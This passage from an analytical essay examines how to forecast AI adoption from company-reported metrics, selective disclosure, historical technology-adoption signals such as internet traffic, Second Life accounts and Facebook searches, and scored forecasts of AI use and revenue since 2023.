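Google's total grew slightly faster during the gap than in the three months before it, so a forecaster who treated the missing totals as a sign of a further slowdown would have been wrong.

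### Why a company might stay quiet

In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed that, under certain conditions, a company gains nothing by withholding a number, because outsiders infer from its silence that the number is bad. Suppose several companies each know their own growth rate and can publish it truthfully at no cost. The fastest-growing company publishes. Outsiders then know that every silent company is growing more slowly, so the next fastest publishes too, to avoid being taken for one of the slower ones. This continues until only the slowest-growing company has no reason to publish.

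AI companies don't meet those conditions, because publishing their numbers can help competitors. A rival could use country figures to decide where to advertise, or retention figures to see which features work. Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 that when publishing does this kind of harm, companies with fairly good news can stay silent, since they gain too little from publishing it. Readers can then infer only that an unpublished number isn't outstanding, not that it is bad.

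Companies may also change what they report when their products change. Microsoft planned to merge its consumer and workplace Copilots into one app, after which separate user counts would make less sense. If people move from ChatGPT to Codex, OpenAI has a reason to broaden its user total to include Codex. Companies may also report less while preparing to sell shares, because US law restricts how they can promote themselves during that time and lawyers often advise them to say less.

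Readers tend to be too trusting. In laboratory experiments published in 2021, Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin had one player decide whether to reveal a number to another. Players usually withheld low numbers, and the other players guessed too high when they saw nothing. People reading company announcements may make the same mistake, although companies, unlike the players, may have innocent reasons for withholding a number.

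### When listed companies dropped a metric

Apple announced on 1 November 2018 that it would stop publishing how many iPhones it sold. It said unit sales had become a poor guide to the business. The latest quarter supported this, as iPhone revenue had risen 29% while unit sales were flat, because people were buying more expensive phones. But two months later Apple cut its revenue forecast for the holiday quarter from at least $89 billion to $84 billion, and iPhone revenue for the quarter fell 15%.

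Twitter announced in February 2019 that it would soon stop publishing its number of monthly users, which had dropped by 9 million in a year, to 321 million. It replaced this with the number of daily users who could see advertisements, which was 126 million and had grown 9%. By the end of 2019 the new count was 152 million, 21% higher than a year earlier. The new measure was a better guide to Twitter's later daily use, even though the company had dropped the old one while it was falling, as a sceptic would expect.

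Netflix stopped publishing quarterly subscriber numbers in 2025, right after adding nearly 19 million in one quarter, a record for the company. These three well-known cases can't show how often a dropped metric precedes bad news. At most, they are a reason to check whether the old metric was already weakening and whether its replacement measures something different.

Larger studies give some reason to be suspicious of when companies report. S. P. Kothari, Susan Shu and Peter Wysocki found in 2009 that US managers, on average, hold back bad news and release good news quickly. Voluntary metrics are still worth collecting, because Dan Givoly and colleagues found in 2019 that news about industry performance measures moved share prices even after accounting for news about earnings and revenue.

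### Figures the law requires

US law requires listed companies to publish revenue, and auditors check the annual figures. No general rule requires them to publish user counts. If a company discusses a metric in the management section of its filings, 2020 guidance from the Securities and Exchange Commission calls for it to define the metric and explain how it is calculated and why it is useful. Under the guidance, the company should also consider explaining any change of method and its effects. These disclosures would help a forecaster a great deal, since they cover most of what is missing from OpenAI's blog posts.

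Google, Microsoft and Meta are already publicly traded, but their executives often give AI usage figures on earnings calls and seldom define them. Laws against misleading investors still apply there, so the figures are unlikely to be invented, but they can be vague.

Anthropic's prospectus is the first large filing from a company that mainly sells AI models, and it contains much more about customers than the company had published before. *The biggest surprises in Anthropic's IPO* (Fried, 2026) reports that half of the Fortune 500 pay Anthropic $100,000 a year, and that these customers spent less than 0.1% of their total expenses on it in the third quarter. These figures suggest wide adoption among the largest American companies and plenty of room for them to spend more.

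Fried's account includes counts of customers by how much they spend, but no count of people who use Claude. A forecaster can't work that number out from the rest of the account, because a customer paying $100,000 could have 400 employees with subscriptions or a single program that sends requests all night. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) also carries the standard warning that its information "is not complete and may be changed".

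The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines to publish their average monthly users in the EU at least every six months. Quinn reports in *ChatGPT Search Inches Toward Strict EU Oversight as Users Surge* that ChatGPT's search feature rose from just over 11 million monthly users in the EU in October 2024 to more than 41 million six months later. For the six months to September 2025, OpenAI reported 120.4 million.

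These figures come out on a schedule, whether or not the news is good, but they are limited as a signal of adoption. They cover only search, which OpenAI was still rolling out, so they grew much faster than ChatGPT as a whole. They are also six-month averages, which understate current use when a product is growing. If monthly users rise steadily from 10 million to 60 million over six months, the published average is 35 million, well below the latest month.

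The law also gives companies an incentive to report fewer users, because a service with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU can face stricter duties, including yearly audits. A company might therefore use a narrow definition of a user for the regulator and a broad one for investors. There is no evidence that OpenAI has done this, but the two kinds of figures shouldn't go into the same series.

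### Keeping a ledger of claims

The simplest way to correct for selective reporting is to record the exact wording of each claim when it appears. A forecaster can then spot a changed definition before calculating growth from the figures. Here are the entries for ChatGPT between 900 million and 1.2 billion weekly users.

| Published in 2026 | Claim | What it covers | Occasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 February | 900 million weekly | ChatGPT | New investment |
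| 31 March | More than 900 million weekly | ChatGPT | Funding round closes |
| 28 July | Just short of 1 billion weekly | ChatGPT | Press report |
| 31 July | More than 1 billion active, no period | "Our models" | Essay on infrastructure |
| 13 August | More than 1 billion weekly | "Our products" | Executive appointment |
| 31 August | More than 1 billion weekly | ChatGPT | Advertising milestone |
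| 29 September | 1.2 billion weekly | "Our collective" users | Developer event |

The 28 July entry comes from The Information (2026). The Next Web notes that it is based on figures OpenAI shared internally, so it should be marked as a leak in the ledger.

It should also record the date each figure describes, if that differs from the publication date. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in August 2025 that the product was about to reach 700 million weekly users, up from 500 million at the end of March (Willison, 2025). The Korean news story that gave 500 million for August was therefore probably repeating the March figure.

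#### Milestones as bounds

An announcement that a product has passed a billion users gives only the latest date it could have done so. Official statements about ChatGPT itself put that date between 31 March, when OpenAI expected to reach a billion users "soon", and 31 August. The leak narrows this five-month range to about five weeks, between 28 July and 31 August.

The same method gives a range for the 900 million milestone. OpenAI announced more than 800 million weekly users on 6 October 2025 and 900 million on 27 February 2026, so ChatGPT presumably passed 900 million somewhere between those dates. The time it took to grow from 900 million to a billion was then:

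- at least 151 days, from 27 February to 28 July 2026
- at most 329 days, from 6 October 2025 to 31 August 2026

Growth from 900 million to a billion is 11.1%. Over 151 days that is an annual rate of 29%, and over 329 days it is 12%:

(1,000 ÷ 900)^(365 ÷ 151) = 1.29

(1,000 ÷ 900)^(365 ÷ 329) = 1.12

Even the top of that range is well below the rate of about 40% a year that ChatGPT averaged over longer periods, so growth must have sped up again afterwards. By 29 September the total was 1.2 billion, or at least 1.15 billion before rounding. Even the lower figure is 15% above the total of a billion nine weeks earlier. Some of that increase could reflect a wider count, but in December OpenAI reported more than 1.2 billion for ChatGPT alone, so most of it was probably real. The longer average doesn't show that growth was slow in spring and fast in late summer.

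#### What a missed update is worth

By mid-July 2026, before the leak, OpenAI had published no new total since the spring. A forecaster might then have thought annual growth of 40% and 20% equally likely, for an average of 30%. Starting from 900 million on 27 February, ChatGPT would pass a billion around 21 June at the faster rate and in late September at the slower one.

At the slower rate there is no milestone to announce yet, so silence is certain. At the faster rate OpenAI would have passed a billion more than three weeks ago, but it might be waiting for a suitable occasion. Suppose the forecaster puts the chance of that at 60%. By Bayes' rule, the probability of fast growth given the silence is:

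(0.5 × 0.6) ÷ (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.375

The chance of fast growth drops from 50% to about 38%, which lowers the growth forecast from 30% to 27.5%. This correction is small but in the right direction. The leak two weeks later was far stronger evidence, because it meant ChatGPT couldn't have grown at 40% since February.

The 60% is a judgement, and it should change when a company has new reasons not to report. *OpenAI makes revenue its 'north star' ahead of its planned IPO* (Constantin, 2026) describes a December memo in which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told staff to put near-term revenue ahead of "proxy metrics" such as weekly users. OpenAI was preparing to go public, but its revenue was nearly 20% below target, so it probably wasn't choosing revenue to draw attention to its best number.

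A forecaster should record the memo in the ledger now, before any silence begins. If OpenAI publishes fewer user counts in 2027, the memo and the share sale will be plausible reasons even if growth is fast. If the forecaster therefore raises the chance of silence under fast growth from 60% to 90%, observing silence would leave the probability of fast growth at 47%, almost where it started.

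## What predicted adoption of earlier technologies

Older technologies have much longer records than generative AI, so we can compare what people counted at the time, what they forecast from it and what happened.

### Internet traffic and the 100-day claim

In April 1998 the US Department of Commerce published an estimate that internet traffic doubled every 100 days. Odlyzko (2010) traced the number's origin in *off-topic*, a message to a network engineers' mailing list. The Commerce Department took the figure from a paper by the software company Inktomi, which credited Mike O'Dell of UUNet, one of the largest carriers of internet traffic.

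Doubling every 100 days would multiply traffic by about 12.6 in a year. Coffman and Odlyzko (2001), in *Growth of the Internet*, compared the claim with traffic on the main long-distance links in the United States. Their figures up to 1994 come from the precise records of NSFNet, a publicly funded network, and the later ones are estimates. The last column of the table shows what traffic would have been if it had doubled every 100 days from the end of 1996.

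| December | Traffic (terabytes a month) | At the 100-day rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 16 | – |
| 1996 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| 1998 | 5,000–8,000 | 236,000 |
| 2000 | 20,000–35,000 | 38 million |

The claim was about right for 1995 and 1996. Traffic grew roughly 92-fold over those two years, doubling about every 112 days, just after web browsers had brought the internet to the general public. From 1997, growth returned to its early-1990s pace of about 100% a year. People kept quoting the rate from the two-year surge for years after it ended, and by December 2000 actual traffic was less than a thousandth of what that rate implied.

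A simple calculation would have been enough to catch the error. Coffman and Odlyzko started with NSFNet's 15 terabytes a month in late 1994 and doubled it every three months until the end of 2000. That much traffic would have required a constant 5 megabits a second for each of 150 million American users. Most homes still used dial-up modems, which could carry about a ninetieth of that.

Researchers disagreed about why so few people checked. CAIDA, a group that measures the internet, said in 2001 that there had been no real data since 1995. Coffman and Odlyzko thought there was plenty of evidence but nobody had been interested enough to look. Both were partly right, because carriers published no national total but some individual networks did publish their traffic.

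In May 1998 JANET, the network that connects British universities, doubled the capacity of its link to the United States. JANET's own statistics show that traffic from the US rose by less than a third, and that the average share of capacity in use on that route on a typical weekday fell from nearly 60% to about 35%. Its press release had seemed to support a popular belief that demand would fill any network, because it described "brisk" use of the new capacity, with afternoon levels above 80 of the 90 megabits a second available.

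Telecom companies built far more capacity than customers needed, and their shares crashed in 2000 when investors realised it. Coffman and Odlyzko found that traffic growth had not collapsed, although some observers assumed it had. At Telstra, Australia's main carrier, internet traffic almost exactly doubled each year from November 1997 to November 2000. Adoption was fast, but the industry was still wrong about the growth rate.

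A forecast based on measured growth did much better. *The size and growth rate of the internet* (Coffman and Odlyzko, 1998) predicted that data traffic would overtake voice traffic on American networks around 2002. At the end of 2000, voice traffic was still larger, at 53,000 terabytes a month, but internet traffic would exceed it after one or two more annual doublings.

Extrapolating from early growth would also have greatly overestimated the spread of modems. Their number in the US grew by about 60% a year between 1965 and 1970, to more than 150,000. At that pace, there would have been 200 billion by 2000. Forecasters in 1970 instead projected growth of 25% to 30% a year, and according to Coffman and Odlyzko, that rate seems to have held for most of the next three decades.

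### Hosts and hits

The number of internet hosts (computers connected to the internet) passed 1,000 in 1984, reached about 100,000 in 1989 and hit a million in 1992, growing 2.4-fold a year on average. In 1995, a survey by the Pew Research Center's predecessor found that only 14% of American adults used the internet. Tracking hosts would therefore have shown years of rapid growth before most Americans had been online.

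Host counts were less useful for forecasting depth of use. They roughly doubled each year in 1995 and 1996, while traffic grew almost tenfold a year. The number of people per host also varied, because one university computer could serve hundreds of students, and companies later put whole offices behind a single internet address.

Evans recalls that the first chart in the analyst Mary Meeker's 1995 report on internet trends showed the number of hosts. Meeker forecast email and web use separately and expected email to be bigger. A rising host count could show that the network was spreading, but not what people would do with it.

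"Hits" were worse, because website owners could raise them by adding images to a page, without attracting a single new visitor.

Even accurate measures can rank technologies differently. Coffman and Odlyzko's figures for the US in 2000 allow a comparison between the internet and mobile phones:

| | Internet | Mobile phones |
|---|---|---|
| Users or subscribers | About 150 million | About 100 million |
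| Traffic, terabytes a month | 20,000–35,000 | About 1,500 |
| Revenue from connections | Under $25 billion | About $49 billion |

The internet had 50% more users than mobile phones did and at least 13 times as much traffic, but mobile phones brought in about twice as much revenue. A short call uses little data but can be worth a lot to the caller.

### Web audiences and dot-com revenue

Most internet companies in the late 1990s had no profits, so investors looked at their audiences. Wong, Trueman and Zhang (2001) tested whether web use helped forecast these companies' revenue between 1998 and 2000. Estimates of traffic growth significantly improved forecasts based on past revenue. But these estimates generally did not improve stock analysts' forecasts, perhaps because the analysts had already considered traffic.

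Analysts almost always forecast too little revenue. Adding past revenue growth made their forecasts more accurate for portals and content sites, but not for online shops.

Wong and colleagues also found that knowing the actual growth in web use in advance would have improved even on the analysts' forecasts. So traffic was related to revenue, but the estimates available at the time were too late or too inaccurate to help informed forecasters.

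Demers and Lev (2000), in *A Rude Awakening*, studied a different outcome, share prices. Their sample covered 84 companies that sold to consumers or depended on visitors, with 118 quarterly observations for 1999 and another 118 for 2000. The audience data came from Nielsen/NetRatings, which tracked a panel of about 50,000 web users. Many of its measures rose and fell together, so Demers and Lev used factor analysis, a way of condensing related measures into a few separate scores. They ended up with three:

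- reach, based mainly on how many people visited
- stickiness, based on time and pages per visit
- loyalty, based on how often people returned

They then estimated how each score was related to a company's market value divided by its quarterly revenue, while accounting for costs and cash reserves. A score one point higher, or roughly one standard deviation, went with the following differences in that ratio:

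| Score | 1999 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | +27.7 | +22.2 |
| Stickiness | +38.7 | +14.1 |
| Loyalty | Not significant | Not significant |

The 2000 sample combines prices from February, before most of the crash, with prices from the end of May, after it. Investors still paid for large audiences, but stickiness counted for much less than before. Loyalty became significant in both years once Demers and Lev also accounted for business alliances, so whether it appears to matter depends on what else is in the model.

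Audience data did little to predict the next month's share returns. In 1999 the correlation between a company's reach and its return a month later was 0.12, which is weak but statistically significant. By 2000 it was 0.08 and no longer significant. Changes in reach didn't predict the next month's returns in either year.

Demers and Lev found one warning sign before the crash. Companies whose share prices were high in early 2000, given their audiences and finances, tended to see their price-to-sales ratios fall more that spring. The correlation was −0.29 across 48 companies, too weak to reliably predict how any one company would fare.

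*Internet Traffic and Portfolio Returns* (Lazer, Lev and Livnat, 2001) found that companies with above-median traffic had better stock returns than the rest. This is weak evidence about adoption, because share prices reflect expectations about a company as well as how many people use it. The revenue study is more relevant to forecasting AI use, and it found a modest role for traffic.

### Registered accounts in Second Life

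Second Life is an online virtual world that the company Linden Lab opened in 2003. In 2007 its home page gave prominence to its number of "residents", and the National Basketball Association, the food company Kraft and many journalists repeated that number as a count of users. Wagner (2007), in *Why Is Linden Lab Still Publicizing Misleading Usage Stats?*, explained that a resident was just an account that someone had created. Other counts from that spring were much lower:

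| What was counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Accounts ever created, 4 May | 6.07 million |
| People who had ever created an account, end of March | 3.2 million |
| Accounts that had logged in within 60 days, 7 May | 1.62 million |
| People who logged in during March | 1.28 million |
| People still using it after three months | Under 320,000 |

The 60-day count and the March estimate by the research firm comScore appear in BetaNews' *How Many Users Does Second Life Really Have?* (2007). The last row is Wagner's estimate, based on Linden Lab's statement that about 10% of users remained after three months. BetaNews also applied the 10% to comScore's figure and got 128,300 habitual users. That is probably too low, because comScore had already excluded everyone who didn't log in that month.

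New people were arriving fast. The total number who had ever joined grew by 39%, 21% and 20% in three consecutive months. But few of them stayed. Fox News' *'Second Life' User Numbers Don't Quite Add Up* published a way to separate returning users from newcomers:

returning users = everyone who logged in this month − people who logged in for the first time

About 1.42 million people tried Second Life in 2006. By this method, 135,899 of them, just under 10%, came back in January 2007. Even that share may be slightly high, because the subtraction mixes accounts with people.

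In a comment that appears in CNNMoney's *Why Second Life Numbers DO Matter* (2007), the internet scholar Clay Shirky asked for the right numbers: how many people had created a Second Life avatar, how many of them had returned at least 30 days later, and how fast that second number was growing.

In April 2007, the research firm Gartner predicted that 80% of active internet users would have a "second life" in a virtual world by the end of 2011 (iTnews, *Most web users to have 'second life' by 2011*). It also advised most companies to limit their spending on virtual worlds for the time being. Downes (2007), in *80% with a Second Life*, thought the prediction had an outside chance if Gartner meant that people would try a virtual world once, and no chance if it meant active participation.

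More than two billion people were online by 2011, so the forecast implied over 1.6 billion participants. In 2013 Linden Lab reported that Second Life had 36 million accounts but only about a million monthly users. Accounts had grown sixfold since the spring of 2007, while monthly use had, if anything, fallen below comScore's earlier estimate. Other virtual worlds had far too few users to make up the difference.

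### Google searches for Facebook

In January 2014 two engineers at Princeton University forecast that Facebook would soon lose most of its users. Cannarella and Spechler (2014), in *Epidemiological modeling of online social network dynamics*, treated a social network as an infection. People catch it from users, and later catch the urge to leave from people who have left. The number of users, *I*, changes according to this equation:

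change in *I* = β*IS*/*N* − ν*IR*/*N*

Here *S* is the number of people who might join, *R* the number who have left or refuse to join, and *N* the total. The constants β and ν set how fast joining and leaving spread, respectively.

They didn't have Facebook's user data, so they used the number of Google searches for its name. They first tried the model on MySpace, an earlier social network that had risen and collapsed. It fitted MySpace's searches with 75% less squared error than a standard epidemic model. They then applied it to Facebook, whose searches had begun to decline in 2013.

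The best fit predicted that Facebook would shrink to 20% of its peak by around the start of 2015. The fitted curves gave a range from July 2014 to February 2016 for this decline, although the paper's conclusion put it between 2015 and 2017. Facebook had 1.86 billion monthly users at the end of 2016, 17% more than a year earlier, according to its parent company, Meta. Verdict reported 2.13 billion for the end of 2017.

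One problem was that Google searches for Facebook had stopped tracking its use. Planet Princeton's *Facebook Pokes Fun at Princeton, Debunks Study* (2014) notes that in Facebook's early days people reached the site by typing its name into Google. Phone apps removed that step. According to Meta, by December 2016, 1.15 billion of Facebook's 1.23 billion daily users used it on mobile devices. ChatGPT's web visits became a poor measure of its use for much the same reason.

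The data also needed a correction that was hard to check. Searches for Facebook jumped by about 20% in one week in October 2012. Cannarella and Spechler assumed that Google had changed something and multiplied all later values by 0.804. Without the correction, the 2013 figures would have been 24% higher, which would probably have hidden much of the decline.

Cannarella and Spechler's model would have predicted an eventual collapse whatever the data, because once a few people have left, more follow and nobody returns. They acknowledged that it predicts decline for every social network. *Analysis of Infectious-Recovery Epidemic Models for Membership Dynamics of Online Social Networks* (Cooney, Prieto-Castrillo and Bar-Yam, 2016) confirmed this mathematically and introduced a version that has the same early growth but can end with any share of people still using the network. Early growth therefore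 can't show which version is right.

Facebook's data scientists replied within days. Language Log's *The pending demise of Facebook (and Princeton)* quotes their joke that the study was innovative for using search data "instead of studying the actual engagement trends". They applied the same approach to Princeton and predicted that it would have no students by 2021.

### Electric motors and the wait for productivity

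Thomas Edison opened a power station in New York in 1882. The economic historian Paul David, in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), found that electric motors still provided less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899. They did not reach half until about 1920.

The delay had a lot to do with factory design. A steam engine turned a long overhead shaft, and belts carried its power to every machine. At first, many owners replaced the engine with one large electric motor and kept the shaft and belts, which saved some fuel but changed little else. The larger gains came when each machine got its own motor, because owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work, stop one without stopping the rest, and build lighter, single-storey factories. Owners of older factories that still made money had little reason to rebuild.

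Manufacturing productivity grew about five percentage points a year faster in the 1920s than in the 1910s. David found that the growth of electric motor capacity could statistically account for about half of the increase. Motors' share of power was therefore a good measure of adoption, but a forecaster who expected productivity to rise as soon as factories got electricity would have been decades too early.

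Counting factories with electricity would have made adoption look further along, because many installed electric lights long before they changed their machinery. Similarly, a firm that counts as an AI adopter may not have reorganised any of its work. The forty-year delay may not apply to AI, because changing software is usually cheaper than building a factory.

### Subscriptions, shipments and people

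Mobile phone subscriptions followed adoption closely at first. According to Coffman and Odlyzko's figures, American subscriptions rose 22-fold, from 4.4 million in June 1990 to 97 million in June 2000. Annual revenue grew only 12-fold because revenue per subscription fell from about $970 to $510. Estimating phone adoption from revenue would have missed nearly half of the growth.

Mobile subscriptions later came to outnumber subscribers. GSMA, the mobile operators' trade group, estimated that at the end of 2023 there were about 8.6 billion SIM connections but only 5.6 billion people with a mobile subscription. Many people had a second phone, or several SIM cards to take advantage of different prices.

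Subscription figures can also understate use, as Jeffrey James and Mila Versteeg showed in 2007 for Africa, where families and neighbours often shared a phone. The number of users per subscription can therefore start above one and fall below it as phones get cheaper. Extrapolating subscriptions through that change would overstate how quickly new people are getting access.

Shipments pose a related problem, because some new devices replace old ones:

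devices in use = devices in use a year ago + shipments − devices retired

When a product is new, hardly any devices are old enough to retire, so shipments closely match growth in use. As the market matures, more shipments replace retired devices. Apple sold about 218 million iPhones in its 2018 financial year, almost the same as the year before. It also said that the number in active use rose by 75 million during 2018, to 900 million. Roughly 143 million phones must therefore have gone out of use over the year, and about two-thirds of sales offset that loss. The number in use grew by 9% even though sales were flat.

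Adding up all past shipments makes the opposite mistake. Evans notes that Google used to publicise "cumulative activations" of Android, its phone software. Like Second Life's count of residents, that total never falls, so it includes phones that their owners have since thrown away.

### Quick arrival and shallow use across countries

In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (2018), the economists Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri compared how 25 major technologies spread around the world over two centuries. They separated two things that a single adoption figure combines: the adoption lag, which is the time between a technology's invention and its arrival in a country, and how intensively the country uses it once it arrives, after allowing for the country's income.

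They estimated both from the shape of each country's adoption curve. If two countries follow the same path but one starts 20 years later, the later country's curve is shifted to the right. If a country starts at the same time as another but uses less of the technology throughout, its curve is shifted down.

Adoption lags shrank from more than a century on average for steam and motor ships to around 15 years or less for mobile phones and the internet. Poor countries also caught up with rich ones in how soon they got new technologies, but the gap in how intensively they used them widened. According to Comin and Mestieri, differences in lags explain a significant part of why incomes diverged in the nineteenth century, and differences in intensity explain the divergence in the twentieth.

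Across 25 earlier technologies, the date a technology reached a country was, on average, a poor predictor of how much people there would use it. ChatGPT is available in most countries and has more users in India than in the United States, but those facts don't show whether use per person will converge across countries. AI may not follow that average pattern, because it runs on phones and networks that many poorer countries already have.

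### Technologies that failed

All 25 of those technologies were important enough to spread around the world. Studying only successes makes early growth look like a better signal than it is. Suppose 10 of 100 new technologies succeed, and early sales double for all 10 successes and for 30 of the 90 failures. A historian who studied only the successes would find that sales had doubled early for every one. But only 10 of the 40 technologies with doubling sales succeeded, so a forecaster who saw sales double would be right to put the chance of success at only 25%.

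Some technologies failed despite strong early numbers. The research firm DisplaySearch estimated that manufacturers shipped 2.3 million 3D televisions in 2010, 24 million in 2011 and 41 million in 2012. Many buyers probably wanted a good television and got 3D with it. Few people watched much in 3D, and the last major manufacturers dropped the feature in 2017.

Google+, Google's social network, had 90 million users in January 2012, seven months after its launch. comScore estimated that visitors on personal computers spent about three minutes a month there, compared with six to seven hours on Facebook. When Google announced in 2018 that it would close the consumer version, it said 90% of sessions lasted less than five seconds.

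Some technologies failed before they had grown much. Coffman and Odlyzko list several that experts considered extremely promising, including video telephones and ISDN digital phone lines. Video calls became common much later, when they came free on computers and phones people already owned. A forecast can therefore be right about what people will eventually do but wrong about when they will do it and which product they will use.

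Researchers can reduce the bias towards survivors by choosing their cases before they know the outcome. Demers and Lev came fairly close. They kept acquired companies in the sample until the acquisition, and gave a score of zero to sites too small for the Nielsen panel to measure. Their sample still left out companies that failed before going public. Cannarella and Spechler had the opposite bias, since they tested their model on MySpace because it had collapsed.

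### Signals that led, coincided or misled

The table sorts the signals by how they related to later adoption or, for electric motors, to productivity.

| Signal | Case | Result | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connected hosts | Internet | Led | 8 years, from a million hosts to about half of US adults online |
| Share of users who return | Second Life | Led | Nearly 5 years before Gartner's 2011 deadline |
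| Time per user | Google+ | Led | More than 6 years before Google announced its closure |
| Motors' share of factory power | Electricity | Coincided with faster productivity growth | Little or none |
| Measured traffic | Internet | Coincided with use | Little or none |
| Web traffic estimates | Dot-com revenue | Helped beyond past revenue, but not beyond analysts | Too little to help analysts |
| Subscriptions | Mobile phones | Coincided, then overstated people | Little or none |
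| Device shipments | iPhone | Matched growth early, misled later | Little or none |
| Accounts ever created | Second Life | Misled | – |
| Google searches | Facebook | Misled after people moved to apps | – |
| New capacity | Telecom networks | Misled | – |

These lead times are rough. The internet's lead time would be 11 years if measured from 100,000 hosts instead of a million, and nobody in 1989 could have known which threshold would matter. Google+ might also have closed earlier if its owner had had less money.

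The two clearest leading signals, low retention and little time per user, were signs of failure, but neither shows how to predict when a successful product will spread. Products that people kept returning to could spread, but how long that took also depended on price, competition and the work of reorganising around them. A forecaster can therefore be fairly confident in lowering the forecast for a product that few new users return to, even while its user count is rising fast, but needs a much wider range of dates for a product that retains its new users.

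Metrics that became misleading had often tracked adoption well before. Searches for Facebook rose with its use until people started opening an app instead, and iPhone sales tracked growth in use until most buyers already had an iPhone. In both cases the relationship broke because adoption had reached a new stage, so a long record of close correlation did not guarantee that the metric would keep working. An independent count of users, even once a year, would have revealed the break.

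## Testing the signals against AI adoption since 2023

Companies and forecasters have published many predictions about AI use and revenue since 2023, and the target dates for some have now passed. So far, few of those have been clearly more accurate than assuming that growth would continue at its previous pace. Revenue has also been a poor guide to how many firms use AI.

### Scoring a forecast

A fair test uses only what people knew when they made the forecast. For quantities that grow by multiplying, a good measure of the miss is the log error, where ln is the natural logarithm:

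log error = ln(forecast ÷ outcome)

The log error is zero for a perfect forecast, positive for one that was too high and negative for one that was too low. A forecast of twice the outcome scores +0.69 and a forecast of half the outcome scores −0.69, whereas percentage errors would be +100% and −50%, which makes overestimates look worse. Small log errors are close to percentage errors, so 0.05 means a miss of about 5%.

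Almost anyone who predicted that AI use would grow has been right, so getting the direction right proves little. The benchmark should be a naive forecast of "same growth as before":

next year's value = this year's value × (this year's value ÷ last year's value)

For example, the share of US firms using AI was 3.7% in the fall of 2023, according to the *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025). Judging by the growth that Allen reports, it was 5.7% a year later. Growth at the same rate for another year would have given 8.8% in September 2025. The actual figure was 9.6%, a log error of −0.09, whereas a forecast of no change would have had an error of −0.52. Downloads or seat sales would have improved the growth forecast only if including them had brought the absolute error below 0.09.

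### What firms said they would do

The Census Bureau's business survey asks firms whether they use AI now and whether they expect to in six months. *AI Expectations and Outcomes*, a July 2026 working paper by Highfill and Samuels, economists at the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, uses answers from 2023 to 2026 to compare the share of firms that expected to use AI with the share that reported using it six months later.

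At first, adoption was slower than firms expected. TechInformed reports that in the third quarter of 2023 firms expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter in six months, but it grew by 14%. Adoption then outpaced expectations for a short period and has been close to them since. In the last quarter of 2025, just over 20% of firms expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% said they were in the second quarter of 2026. (The two-week results for April and May were no higher than 20%, so the 21% may reflect June or a different way of averaging.)

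The log error for that last forecast is about −0.05. The naive forecast starts from 17.3% in November 2025 and repeats the 68% annual growth that Allen found under the old survey question. It gives 22.4%, a log error of +0.07, which is nearly as good. One comparison this close can't show that plans are the better signal.

The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use* reports that firms' predictions were within 2 percentage points of actual use on average, but accuracy varied greatly by industry. A two-point miss is more serious in industries where fewer firms use AI. In August 2025, about 25% of firms in the information sector used AI, roughly ten times the share in hotels and restaurants. Overestimating by two points would be a log error of 0.08 for the information sector and about 0.59 for hotels and restaurants.

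At the end of 2025, even firms in two industries that use a lot of AI underestimated how much their use would grow by the second quarter of 2026, according to TechInformed. The two industries were finance and insurance, and professional, scientific and technical services.

A close match between totals can also hide many wrong predictions. Suppose 20 of 100 firms expect to use AI in six months. If 14 of them do, along with 7 of the other 80, the total is 21. The forecast is off by only one firm, although 13 firms wrongly predicted their own use. These errors don't matter for forecasting the national share as long as they keep cancelling out.

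Highfill and Samuels suggest that firms are learning to predict their own use, but the survey's wording also changed in November 2025. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) reports that, shortly before the change, 10% of firms used AI and 14% expected to within six months, a rise of 40%. Under the new wording, firms expected a rise of less than 20%. If they had still expected 40%, they would have forecast about 24% adoption, which is too high. Some of the improvement may come from the new wording.

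Firms' reasons for adopting AI were a weaker guide than their plans. Highfill and Samuels compared the motives that early adopters gave for using AI in 2016–2018 with each industry's later production data. Productivity grew relatively faster in industries where more firms wanted to expand their range of goods or services. Where firms wanted to automate tasks, labour's contribution to output growth showed no statistically significant fall.

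### Extending the trend

Epoch AI checked OpenAI's revenue trend in December 2025. The company's run rate had been $13 billion in August and was growing about 4.3-fold a year, which implied $21 billion by the end of December. The actual figure in mid-December was $19 billion, a log error of +0.10. More than half of that gap arises because the two figures are for different dates. At that pace, revenue would have grown about another 6% by the end of the month.

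Epoch AI reasonably concluded that growth was roughly on trend, but four months is too short to test a growth rate. Threefold annual growth would have given $19 billion, which is at least as close. Epoch AI also made the calculation when it already knew the result. Extending the same trend into 2026 is a harder test:

| Date | Trend from August 2025 | Reported run rate | Log error |
|---|---|---|---|
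| December 2025 | $21 billion | $19 billion | +0.10 |
| August 2026 | $56 billion | Over $40 billion | +0.33 |
| End of November 2026 | $80 billion | About $50 billion | +0.48 |

Although the trend overestimated OpenAI in August 2026, it underestimated OpenAI and Anthropic combined. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts the two companies' combined run rate at $2.1 billion at the start of 2024, $6.5 billion a year later, $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion that August. Repeating 2024's growth rate would have given about $20 billion for the start of 2026, a third too low. Repeating 2025's growth rate would have given $79 billion for August 2026, a quarter too low.

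You and Bye suggest that growth sped up because AI coding agents became good enough to be widely useful around the release of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025. They see a precedent in ChatGPT's launch, after which OpenAI's revenue grew more than tenfold in 2023 and then threefold in 2024. If coding agents follow that pattern, a naive forecast made in 2026 will be too high, because it will repeat a one-off jump.

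Epoch AI also used the two companies' trends to predict when Anthropic's revenue would overtake OpenAI's. With OpenAI growing 3.4-fold a year and Anthropic tenfold, their projected revenues crossed in August 2026 at about $43 billion, with a 90% range from February 2026 to April 2027. Epoch AI found weak evidence that Anthropic's growth had slowed to sevenfold a year since July 2025, which would have moved the date to December 2026.

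The two companies' run rates crossed around the end of March. In the first quarter, Anthropic's run rate more than tripled from $9 billion, and the combined total was then about $55 billion, split roughly equally. Anthropic counts partner sales in full, which made the crossing slightly earlier. The date was within Epoch AI's forecast range but four or five months before its central estimate. Adjusting for the apparent slowdown would have made the forecast less accurate.

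### Companies' own targets

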